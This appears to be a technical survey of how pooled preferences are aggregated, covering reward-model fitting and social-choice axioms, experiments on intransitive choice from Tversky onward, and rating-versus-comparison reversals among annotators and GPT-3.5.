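r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Each voter also has a list of weights, which defines a direction in feature space, and she prefers whichever option lies further in that direction. Only the direction matters, because doubling all of her weights changes none of her preferences.

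A voter can be a person or a written principle. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, take voters to be principles. This suits methods such as Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide the comparisons between responses. They simplify by treating each principle as a direction, based on the hypothesis that networks represent some high-level concepts as directions. They also think unanimity matters more for principles than for people, because a few principles can easily agree about a pair of responses, while a large group of raters rarely does.

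Ge and colleagues test fitted rewards against two requirements:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers A to B, the reward is higher for A than for B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with a majority of voters on every pair, and some weighted sum can produce that ranking, the reward produces it.

The fit chooses the weights that minimise a total loss. For each voter and pair, the loss depends on the score of the option the voter rejected minus the score of the one she preferred. Ge and colleagues prove that the fit fails both requirements if the loss function falls below its value at zero somewhere and is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry model's cross-entropy loss, the hinge loss and the exponential loss. It shows only that the fit fails for some set of options and voters, and the fit may meet both requirements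 on many other datasets.

A weighted sum that respects every unanimous preference always exists here, because each voter's own weights do so. The fit simply doesn't choose one.

### A counterexample with two principles

The paper's counterexample uses two features, which could be the detail and clarity of a response. Suppose two-thirds of the votes come from a principle with direction (1,1), which gives both features equal positive weight. The rest come from a principle with direction (−1,0), which gives detail negative weight and clarity no weight. The table gives each response's marks relative to response c.

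| Response | Detail | Clarity | Score from (1,1) | Score from (−1,0) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The principles split two to one on each of the three pairs. The labels record only which response won, so they do not show that, under the first principle, the gap between b and c is larger than the gap between a and b. The Bradley–Terry fit puts b midway between a and c.

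These evenly spaced scores determine the fitted weights. Moving from b to a adds one point of detail and raises the score by 0.47, so the weight on detail is 0.47. Moving from c to b adds one point of detail and one of clarity but raises the score by the same 0.47, so the weight on clarity is 0.

These weights are the second principle's direction with the sign reversed. When two principles disagree about every pair, weights that oppose the minority principle predict the majority's labels as well as weights that support the majority principle. The two sets of weights make different predictions only on pairs where the principles agree.

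The counterexample then adds a response c′ at (−0.01, 0.02), with slightly less detail and slightly more clarity than c. Both principles give c′ a score of 0.01 and c a score of zero, so both prefer c′. The counterexample also adds near-copies of a and b, at (1.99, 1) and (0.99, 1). Refitting to all 15 pairs barely changes the weights, which become about (0.46, 0.02). These weights give c′ a score of −0.004, so the model ranks it below c, contrary to both principles.

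The result also violates majority consistency. The first principle has two-thirds of the votes, so its ranking agrees with the majority on every pair. A weighted sum using the first principle's weights produces that ranking.

The printed proof mistakenly puts c′ at (−ε, δε) with δ below 1, where the first principle would rank c′ below c. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the proof uses an incorrect direction and that the theorem holds once this is corrected. The position of c′ used here also avoids the problem for Bradley–Terry.

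The model barely reverses c and c′, giving c′ a 49.9% chance of beating c. If all three near-copies are ten times further from the originals, with c′ at (−0.1, 0.2), the model ranks the pair correctly, because misranking it would now worsen the fit too much.

But developers also use reward models to score responses outside the training data. Each principle would give a response at (−5, 10) a score of 5. The weights fitted to the 15 pairs give it about −2, so the model predicts that the response would beat c only 11% of the time. A language model trained on this reward would learn to make its responses more detailed but less clear, even where both principles favor the reverse.

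A sum of the principles' own scores with positive weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem, can't overrule principles that all agree. If every principle scores one response higher than another, the sum does too. But pooled labels don't contain those scores, so the weights have to be estimated from wins and losses.

### A limited budget of weight

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a one-voter example, so there is no disagreement to resolve. In one version, the voter's direction is (0.5, 1), and the options are a = (1,0), b = (0,0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). She scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so she ranks them a, c, b.

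If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the best-fitting weights are about (0.998, 0.055). These give c a score of −0.094, which puts it below b.

| Comparison | Length of the difference | Loss with the voter's weights, scaled to length 1 | Loss with the best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 1.10 | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.14 | 0.671 | 0.741 |
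| Total | | 1.677 | 1.344 |

Options b and c are so close together that their scores can't differ by much under any weights of length 1, so ranking them correctly reduces the loss only slightly. The other two comparisons are between options that are far apart and differ almost entirely in the first feature, so putting the weight there reduces the loss much more. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on the weights to a budget. Large differences between options and directions that appear often in the data have more influence on how the fit allocates it.

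Without the limit on the weights, a single voter would cause no problem. Once the weights rank every pair correctly, doubling them lowers the loss further, so the fit can satisfy even the shortest comparison. When several voters disagree, the disputed pairs also limit the weights, because a large score gap raises the loss for the voters on the losing side. In the example with two principles, the weights have no explicit limit, but the disputed pairs keep the weight on detail near 0.46.

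### More flexible reward models

If a model could give each option any score, a Bradley–Terry fit to complete rankings would respect unanimity. The scores would put the options in the same order as their Borda counts, and an option that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count.

A weighted sum can produce any ranking only when there are few options relative to the number of features. With two features, it can give any scores, up to an added constant, to three responses that don't lie on a line. Nasipuri and colleagues show that with d features it can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 options, except in special arrangements such as three options on a line. Preference datasets usually contain far more responses than a model has features.

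Hollender and Kraiczy first make the reward more flexible by allowing polynomials, which can include squares and products of the features. They prove that both requirements still fail for any fixed degree. Their proof uses two principles. One ranks options by the first feature and has, for example, two-thirds of the votes, and the other ranks them by the second. The principles agree about only one pair. In every other comparison, the option with more of the first feature has less of the second, and it trails on the second by more than it leads on the first.

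The best-fitting reward is close to −x₁ − x₂, so it falls when either feature rises. It still predicts the majority's choice in the disputed pairs, because the drop in the second feature raises the reward more than the rise in the first lowers it. But in the one pair on which the principles agree, the better option has slightly more of both features, so the reward ranks it below the other. Allowing squares and products of the features does not help, because no other polynomial of degree two or less fits as well on these options.

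This construction needs more options as the degree of the polynomial grows, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. For any one of these datasets, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each option its own score, which would remove the problem under Bradley–Terry.

The result for neural networks is narrower. Hollender and Kraiczy consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They prove that, for every width of two or more, Pareto optimality can fail when all the parameters stay within some finite bound. They do not prove the same for majority consistency. They conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers of a fixed size.

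The construction needs 27 options for a hidden layer of width 2 and 1,683 for width 10. At width 4,000, it would need about 96 billion. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but this theorem alone gives little reason to expect the failure in a large network.

### Balancing the comparisons

The budget explanation is a reason to change the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fitted weighted sum satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space uniformly and all the feature differences have the same length. The proof also requires that at least two voters have different directions and that the loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and increasing at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is. The guarantee also covers pairs outside the training data.

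With uniform data and weights of a given length, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and the voter's direction, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them by some amount towards the difference that everyone prefers would reduce their angle to every voter's direction. This would lower the total loss, so the weights could not have been the best fit.

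Uniform directions are not enough if the lengths vary with direction. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two weighted voters and two features, in which the lengths trace out an ellipse. A developer can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. Balancing the directions is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

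It is also unclear what "uniform" should mean for a real network's features. Changing the units of one feature stretches the space along that axis, which changes the lengths and directions of the differences but not any voter's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether such a space has a natural standard of balance.

Majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data, though this may not be a defect. If one principle has 51% of the votes and another has 49%, majority consistency requires the reward to copy the first and ignore the second, and to do the reverse if the shares are swapped. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that developers may prefer a compromise between the two.

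### Rules that satisfy both requirements

Ge and colleagues first try a different way to choose the weights, using a loss that penalises the reward for disagreeing with the majority on each pair, regardless of the majority's size. This restores majority consistency. If some weights reproduce every majority preference, scaling them up brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, whereas under any other ranking the loss on at least one pair stays well away from its minimum.

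Unanimity still fails for every rule that depends only on which option wins each majority vote. The proof uses nine options and four features. Eight options lie one unit from the origin, one in each direction along each feature. The ninth, c*, lies at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and beats every other option by a majority.

Like the generalist, c* loses to some other option under every set of weights. Its score is at most four-fifths of the largest weight in absolute value, and one of the other eight options scores exactly that absolute value, so the rule must rank some option above c*. For whichever option that is, Ge and colleagues construct five voters with the same majority results who all prefer c* to it. Because the rule uses only majority results, it gives these voters the same ranking and overrules all five.

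Their solution starts from the Copeland score, the number of other options that an option beats by a majority. It fills the ranking from the top, one place at a time. For each place, it takes the remaining option with the highest Copeland score that a weighted sum can put there without changing the places above or reversing a unanimous preference. A linear programme can check whether an option meets these conditions.

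This rule satisfies both requirements. It also ranks an option first whenever more than half the voters do, and the winner stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking. If Kemeny's rule is restricted to rankings that a weighted sum can produce, it satisfies majority consistency but no longer satisfies Pareto optimality.

To use the Copeland-based rule, a developer needs to know which option wins each majority vote and which preferences are unanimous, but could estimate both by sampling. The rule also assumes that some weighted sum respects all the unanimous preferences. Such a sum exists if every voter ranks options by a weighted sum of the model's features, but real annotators may not. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and don't claim that the rule would outperform existing training methods.

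### The cost of enforcing agreement

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about voters. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each option's score:

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + s(x).

With enough slack, a reward can produce any ranking. For example, if three options have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no weighted sum can rank the middle one first, but a weight of 1 plus a slack of just over 1 on the middle option can. The researchers look for the smallest total slack that makes the reward agree with every unanimous and majority preference by at least a set margin. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the researchers first remove enough of them to break it, but never remove a unanimous preference.

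A linear programme finds the total slack needed, which is never more than about ηm²/4 for m options and a margin of η. Some datasets need at least half that amount. The researchers interpret this total as a measure of how far people's preferences are from any that the features can express.

Responses outside the dataset have no slack, so only the weights can be used to rank them, and the weights that need the least slack may rank badly without it. The paper gives an example with four options described by a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. One voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3, from best to worst. The weight that needs the least total slack, about 3.0, is negative. Without slack, it gets four of the six pairs wrong, while a positive weight would get only two wrong.

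A second version of the method therefore also adds a penalty for each pair that the weights fail to rank correctly by the required margin. In this example, it finds a positive weight but raises the total slack to about 5.0.

### Tests on people's rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues tested these methods on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project. In that project, groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written about a topic. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 groups and used a pretrained text encoder to describe each of the 2,000 statements with 768 features. They counted how often the fitted weights, without any slack, reversed the groups' preferences.

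| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Least slack with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The fitted Bradley–Terry weights reversed some unanimous preferences. The reported percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so the 2.24% reversal rate amounts to roughly 17 pairs, compared with about three for the method with the penalty. Most of the reversals were avoidable, since other weights on the same features produced far fewer.

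Enforcing the preferences also took little slack. The margin was 0.00001, so the theoretical limit for the basic method was 10, but it used a total of only 0.002, or about a tenth of the margin per statement.

The comparison favors the new methods because they directly target the pairs that the researchers counted. The paper also describes no test on pairs held out from the fitting, so with 768 weights, some of the new methods' advantage may come from fitting details of these particular rankings. The researchers kept every weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the Bradley–Terry optimiser after at most 100 steps, which may have added to its errors.

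The advantage of the method with the penalty on unanimous pairs was less consistent with fewer features. In five of eight further tests, which used between 25 and 500 features, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than that method did. With 500 features, for example, Bradley–Terry reversed 3.3% of them and the method with the penalty reversed 5.1%. Bradley–Terry did worse on the other majority pairs in all eight tests.

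A likely reason is that Bradley–Terry counts individual votes. When two statements have equal scores, a unanimous group of five pushes the scores apart five times as strongly as a group that splits three to two, other things being equal. The new method's penalty counts each case as one pair, regardless of the margin. A developer who cares most about unanimity might therefore do better to give unanimous pairs extra weight than to enforce every narrow majority.

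### What this implies for trained reward models

The counterexamples prove that a fitted reward can overrule everyone, but they don't show how often this happens. The Habermas Machine test is closer to practice because its rankings came from real people, but the researchers fitted only the weights on a fixed set of features, while developers often train the whole network. Training the features could remove some of these reversals or create others.

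Some of the reversals in that test also fall outside Ge and colleagues' theorem, in which some choice of weights always respects every unanimous preference. Real people may agree about a statement for reasons that the features don't capture, and then every choice of weights will reverse some of their shared preferences. On samples of 100 groups, Bradley–Terry's reversals rose from 5.7% with 100 features to 14.9% with 25, which fits this explanation.

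Ordinary preference data make the problem hard to detect. Annotators judged each pair in HH-RLHF on only one principle, so the labels do not show where helpfulness and harmlessness agree. A developer who had each pair judged on every principle could count how often the fitted sum reverses a preference that all the principles share. The developer could also fit a separate score for each principle and add the scores with positive weights. That sum would never reverse a preference that all the fitted scores share.

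## Experiments on whether one person's choices form cycles

Pooled choices can form a cycle even when each person has a transitive ranking. To test whether one person's preferences form cycles, experimenters have to show that person the same pairs many times, because one round of choices can be cyclic by chance. Tversky ran the best-known experiments of this kind, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results.

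### Choices between five gambles

Tversky's first experiment used five gambles, each of which paid a cash prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The card for each gamble gave the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so students could compare payoffs easily but could not calculate average winnings. Tversky expected some of them to follow the lexicographic semiorder described earlier and ignore small differences in the odds. They would choose between neighboring gambles by payoff, but would choose e over a because e's odds were clearly better.

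He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates by showing them the four neighboring pairs and the pair of a and e, three times each. He kept the eight who usually chose the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighboring pairs and usually chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times. Other gambles mixed in made earlier answers harder to remember, and the students played some of their chosen gambles for real money.

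One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 80%, c over d 95%, and d over e every time, but chose a over e only 25% of the time. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky expected. The violations were significant at the 5% level for five of those six by his statistical test.

Another student described the rule almost exactly, saying he took the higher payoff when the odds were close and the better odds otherwise. When asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

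The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students a single session with the original gambles and two modified sets. Thirteen met the screening criterion with the original gambles, six when the odds were further apart, and eight when the payoffs were closer together. Someone who flipped a coin for every choice would meet the criterion about 16% of the time, so about six of 36 students would meet it by chance, and only the original gambles produced clearly more than that.

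### Choices between college applicants

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between hypothetical college applicants described by their percentile ranks in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Applicants with more intellectual ability always ranked lower on the other two criteria. Tversky again expected students to ignore small differences in ability but choose the more able applicant when the difference was large, and 15 of the 36 mostly did so in a preliminary session.

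From those answers he estimated how large a difference in ability each student would ignore. He then sorted the 15 students into four groups and made up five new applicants for each group, with adjacent applicants 3, 6, 9 or 12 points apart in ability, depending on the group. About two weeks later, each student compared every pair of their group's applicants three times.

On average, 30.7% of the triples of applicants were intransitive. Tversky calculated that transitive preferences with random variation would produce 19.9%, and that the lexicographic semiorder would produce 30.2%. Five applicants form ten triples, and at most five of these can be intransitive, so the students' average was about three-fifths of the maximum.

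None of the students had noticed that their preferences were intransitive, and some asked to see the record. One said he must have made a mistake, but when he heard the rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

### Screening people and tailoring options

Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they were. Screening does not invalidate that test, because he based his conclusions on new choices the students made afterward. But it means that five of eight, or 63%, is not a valid estimate for students in general. If the ten students he sent home would all have chosen transitively, the rate would be five of 18, or 28%. Both rates apply only to gambles designed to produce cycles.

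Tversky tailored the applicants experiment more closely, fitting the options to each group's estimated threshold. His instructions also told students that ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Those are the two reasons to use a threshold on ability, so some students may have been following a hint.

Regenwetter and colleagues call this selection cherry-picking. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) reply that Tversky described his procedure clearly and that it suited his aims.

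In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky's statistical analysis was also flawed, because he had compared his test statistic with the wrong distribution. Weak stochastic transitivity is a set of inequalities, and the usual chi-square distribution does not apply to tests of such a set. With their correction, only one of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity significantly. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that more accurate methods developed since then put the number at three.

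### Rankings that change from one trial to the next

Regenwetter and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a person's ranking may change between trials. Even a conclusive violation of weak stochastic transitivity would therefore not prove that the person ever had intransitive preferences.

The thesis adviser who always picked the nearest meeting place is one example. A student choosing among Tversky's gambles would produce the same kind of cycle by ranking three of them a > c > e on a third of trials, c > e > a on another third, and e > a > c on the rest.

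This explanation requires the student to rank the middle gamble, c, last on some trials. As the section on voting showed, three options can't form a majority cycle if one of them is never last. Many plausible changes of taste would never put c last. For example, someone might value each gamble at its chance of winning times some power of its payoff, with a higher power on more adventurous days. C is never the worst of the three at any power, so changes of this kind can't produce a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues' model allows all 120 rankings of the five gambles, including those that are hard to explain.

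The model still makes a testable prediction. If every choice follows some transitive ranking, then for any three options x, y and z,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

These conditions are called the triangle inequalities, and the student who always chose d over e violated one of them. If d always ranks above e, then a ranks above e whenever a ranks above d. The student chose a over d 60% of the time and so should have chosen a over e at least 60% of the time, but did so only 25%. The left-hand side is 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35.

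For up to five options and forced choices, the inequalities hold exactly when some mixture of rankings can produce the choice rates. Changing rankings can produce a cycle of three if the person makes each choice no more than two-thirds of the time, but not if the person makes all three more often than that.

### Results with the triangle inequalities

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's gamble data. Six of the eight students broke at least one inequality, but only the one who always chose d over e did so clearly (p = 0.01). Another was borderline (p = 0.05).

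They also tested 107 data sets that pooled the choices of many people. Twelve broke the inequalities, four of them significantly, which is within the error rate of a 5% test. But pooled data are weak evidence about individuals. If half of a group followed one cycle and the other half the reverse, every pair would split evenly and the inequalities would hold. The researchers gave these results less weight than studies of individuals. In those studies, they found no significant violations among five people who had made very large numbers of choices, but found four significant violations in a study of 12 birds.

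Their own experiment repeated Tversky's without screening participants. Eighteen students at the University of Illinois chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. One set was Tversky's with payoffs adjusted for inflation, the gambles in another had equal average winnings, and the third offered prizes such as film rentals and paperback books. One student violated the inequalities significantly in both cash sets, and nobody did in the set with other prizes.

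To check that the test could detect violations, the researchers simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of choice rates that broke the inequalities. The test rejected the model in 76.6% of cases. This average does not measure how well the test would detect slight violations.

The same experiment shows why counting cycles can mislead. When the gambles had equal average winnings, one student's choices formed 55 cyclic triples out of 200 but did not significantly violate the inequalities. Coin flips would produce about 50 cyclic triples. Students could not say that they were indifferent, and people who are indifferent but have to choose will produce many cycles.

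### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, argues that the triangle inequalities can hold when preferences are intransitive and fail when they are transitive. Suppose that a third of the time someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, another third of the time has the reverse cycle, and the rest of the time ranks the options X, Y, Z. This person picks X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z two-thirds of the time each. These rates satisfy both the triangle inequalities and weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person's preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time.

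Conversely, someone who always ranks the options X, Y, Z may press the wrong button on 10% of trials for X against Y, 10% for Y against Z, and 30% for X against Z. They then choose the higher-ranked option 90%, 90% and 70% of the time. These rates, which match the other thesis adviser's, break the triangle inequalities even though the person's preferences are transitive.

Choice rates can't separate these cases, because they discard which answers a person gave together. Birnbaum's method keeps this information by showing each pair twice in the same session. It assumes that true preferences don't change within a session, so a reversal must be an error. If the error rate for a pair is e, people will reverse their choice with probability 2e(1 − e), because one of the two answers must be wrong and the other right. A reversal rate of 32% therefore implies an error rate of 20%. With error rates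 for all the pairs, researchers can estimate how often people truly held each pattern of preferences, including cyclic ones.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used this method with Tversky's gambles and much larger samples. They showed participants each pair twice and estimated how many had cyclic preferences among gambles a, c and e. They also counted how many met a version of Tversky's screening criterion.

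| Group | How the odds appeared | Met the criterion | Estimated to be cyclic on a, c, e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 417 students | Numbers | 8% | 5% |
| 327 students, prizes 100 times larger | Numbers | 9% | 1% |
| 161 students | Pie chart and numbers | 6% | 2% |
| 160 students | Pie chart only | 17% | 6% |
| 139 people recruited online | Pie chart and numbers | 19% | 1% |
| 201 people recruited online | Pie chart only | 27% | 6% |

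In Tversky's groups, 44% and 36% of people met his criterion, and two later replications reported 33% and 36%. Birnbaum and Gutierrez found lower rates in every group, but their rates came closest to these when people saw the odds only as a picture, as Tversky's students had. In every group, most people chose the gamble with the better odds in every pair, and those preferences are transitive.

The estimates in the last column probably miss some people. Someone who chooses by payoff only between immediate neighbors prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, which is a cycle. But they also prefer e to c, c to a and e to a, so an analysis of a, c and e finds a transitive ranking. The screening criterion would count this person, but it also counts people who meet it through random error, so the true rates may lie between the two columns.

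Birnbaum and Gutierrez think most of the remaining cycles come from a perceptual illusion, in which people see two similar slices of a pie chart as equal. To test this against Tversky's explanation, they offered students a choice between a risky gamble, paying $7.25 or $1.25, and a safer one, paying $4.25 or $3.25. Both gambles had the same chance of paying their larger prize, 5% in one version of the choice and 95% in the other.

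Under a lexicographic semiorder or an additive difference model, a probability that is the same in both gambles cancels out, so people should make the same choice in both versions. But 190 of 321 students chose the safer gamble at 5% and the riskier one at 95%, both times they saw each version. So did 26 of the 37 students who had met the screening criterion. Most of the people whose choices looked cyclic were therefore not following Tversky's rule in these other choices.

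### One person's choices over thirty sessions

Birnbaum later applied the method to individuals, using gambles with three equally likely prizes. The color of a single marble, drawn from an urn with equal numbers of each color, determines the prize in every gamble.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

X pays more than Y on red and white, Y pays more than Z on white and blue, and Z pays more than X on red and blue. Someone who chooses the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. The hiring example has the same structure, with criteria in place of colors.

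The experiment used four sets of gambles like this one. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had tried 11 such sets on 100 people in 2018, and Birnbaum took the four that produced the most cycles. Students saw every pair twice in each of 30 sessions, all within two hours. Birnbaum excluded two students who seemed to answer at random, which left 22 participants.

Seven of the 22 had significantly intransitive preferences at least part of the time. Three followed the cycle just described, and four followed its reverse, which can arise when people give extra weight to large differences in prizes. One student followed the expected cycle about 95% of the time. Another did so on 110 of 120 occasions in two of the sets, but had a consistent transitive ranking in the other two.

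A third student gave mixed answers for 21 sessions and then followed the expected cycle without exception for the last eight. The student's choice rates, averaged over all 30 sessions, satisfied the triangle inequalities in all four sets and weak stochastic transitivity in three. Both tests would have missed a cycle that is obvious in the session-by-session record.

The same data cast doubt on the assumption in Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test that every choice is an independent draw from a fixed mixture of rankings. For 21 of the 22 students, choices were more alike in sessions closer together, and this tendency was significant for 14 of them.

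Three students' choices deviated significantly from Birnbaum's model, including those of the student who changed after 21 sessions. Even with these gambles, only an estimated 14% of preferences across all students and sets were cyclic.

### Fitting a model that predicts cycles

Most of these tests ask whether transitive preferences could explain the data. Ranyard and colleagues also ask whether a model that predicts cycles explains them better. In 2020, they simplified Tversky's additive difference model for his five gambles, which are evenly spaced in both odds and payoff. For two gambles that are d steps apart, the advantage of the one with the higher payoff is

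D = a₀ + a₁d,

and the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + e^−D). The two constants vary from person to person.

If a₀ is 1.5 and a₁ is −1, a person chooses the gamble with the higher payoff 62% of the time when the gambles are one step apart, 38% at two steps, 18% at three and 8% at four. The person usually prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so the choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. Such a violation occurs whenever D changes sign between one step and four. If the difference functions for odds and payoff were both linear, D would be proportional to d and could not change sign, which agrees with Tversky's theorem.

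Ranyard and colleagues fitted the model to Tversky's data and six replications. A version that predicts cycles fitted six of Tversky's eight students well. But for five of those six, Iverson and Falmagne had found that weak stochastic transitivity fitted well too. The choice rates in the example above also satisfy the triangle inequalities, so a mixture of changing rankings would produce them equally well. Data from four of the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment were also ambiguous in this way.

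The 2024 paper compares the additive difference model with a threshold model based on the lexicographic semiorder, using Tversky's data and four replications. In the threshold model, a person switches abruptly from choosing by payoff to choosing by odds once the difference in odds is large enough, whereas in the additive difference model the switch is gradual. Where Ranyard and colleagues could make predictions, a version of one of these models that violates weak stochastic transitivity fitted two-thirds of participants well, and better than the alternatives did. For about 20% of all participants, the additive difference model predicted such violations and clearly outperformed the threshold model. This suggests that some people with cyclic choices weigh payoff against odds instead of ignoring small differences.

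They also cite Bayesian analyses, which compare how well transitive and unrestricted models account for the same choices. In 2014, Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for three of Tversky's eight students. Across the four replications, such analyses gave strong evidence against the inequalities for about a quarter of participants. Ranyard and colleagues conclude that violations of transitivity are real and need an explanation, whereas Regenwetter and colleagues see little evidence for them.

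The Bayesian results are stronger evidence, because failing to reject the triangle inequalities does not show that they hold. But the figure of a quarter is not an estimate for people in general, since all five experiments used Tversky's gambles, and in some the analysis covered only participants chosen by a pretest.

### How common the cycles are

Suitably designed options can produce cycles in some people's choices. The clearest cases are the two students who followed the same cycle on more than 90% of occasions in at least some of Birnbaum's sets. Occasional errors would not produce such a consistent pattern, and a mixture of transitive rankings can't produce a cycle in which every choice rate is above two-thirds.

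Researchers still disagree about how many people make cyclic choices. Estimates range from about 1% of people to about a third, depending on the gambles, how the odds are displayed and the statistical method. Even the lowest estimates come from options that researchers designed or selected because they expected cycles. None of these experiments sampled the choices people ordinarily face, so they do not show how often cycles occur in everyday judgements.

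## Ratings against comparisons in annotators and language-model judges

People's scores can contradict their choices even when those choices never form a cycle. An annotator may rate one response 6 out of 7 and another 5, but then pick the second in a side-by-side comparison. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and they studied it in gambling and shopping decades before reward models existed.

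### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students six pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two were worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose a bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students set a higher price for the riskier one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect by using real money, but it remained.

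The usual explanation is that the task changes how much weight people give each criterion. A price is an amount of money, so people pricing a gamble give more weight to its payoffs, while people choosing between gambles give more weight to the chance of winning. Suppose one job applicant has marks of 3 for skill and 1 for experience, and another has 1 for skill and 3 for experience. An employer who gives skill a weight of 0.6 when she compares them and 0.4 when she scores them will choose the first but give the second a higher score. Her choices and her scores each fit a weighted sum perfectly, but with different weights.

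A reversal could also come from a cycle. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the riskier one but prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $6. If she would take the riskier bet over $4 in cash, and $4 in cash over the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. If she would take the $4 over the riskier bet, she priced that bet too high. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman ran this test in 1990. Cycles explained about a tenth of the reversals, and overpricing of the riskier bet alone explained about two-thirds.

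Seeing options together can change how much weight people give each attribute, even when they respond with a price both times. In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number of entries had little effect until people could compare the two.

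Annotators who rate responses one at a time are in the position of Hsee's first group, and those who compare them are in the position of his second.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, were early to measure how often ratings and comparisons of language-model responses disagree. Online workers rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7 and compared them in 500 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did the same for 42,000 pairs. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59% of pairs for the workers and 58% for GPT-3.5.

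| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats, or a tie in both | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involves a tie. Two decent responses often get the same mark on a seven-point scale, so people's ratings tied on 41% of pairs and GPT-3.5's on 57%. Ties were also common in the comparisons. Workers could call the responses equal, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the responses changed GPT-3.5's choice.

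When ratings and comparisons both produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Overall agreement was also not far above chance. If the two formats had been unrelated but had produced the same numbers of ties and wins, they would still have agreed on 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5.

Thirteen people did the ratings and a different 13 did the comparisons, so the human figures don't show that individuals contradict themselves. People also disagreed a lot when they used the same format. Agreement between one annotator's comparisons and the majority of three others was only 62.7%, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. Ordinary differences between people could therefore account for much of the 34%. GPT-3.5 gave both the ratings and the comparisons, so its figure comes closer to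 measuring self-contradiction.

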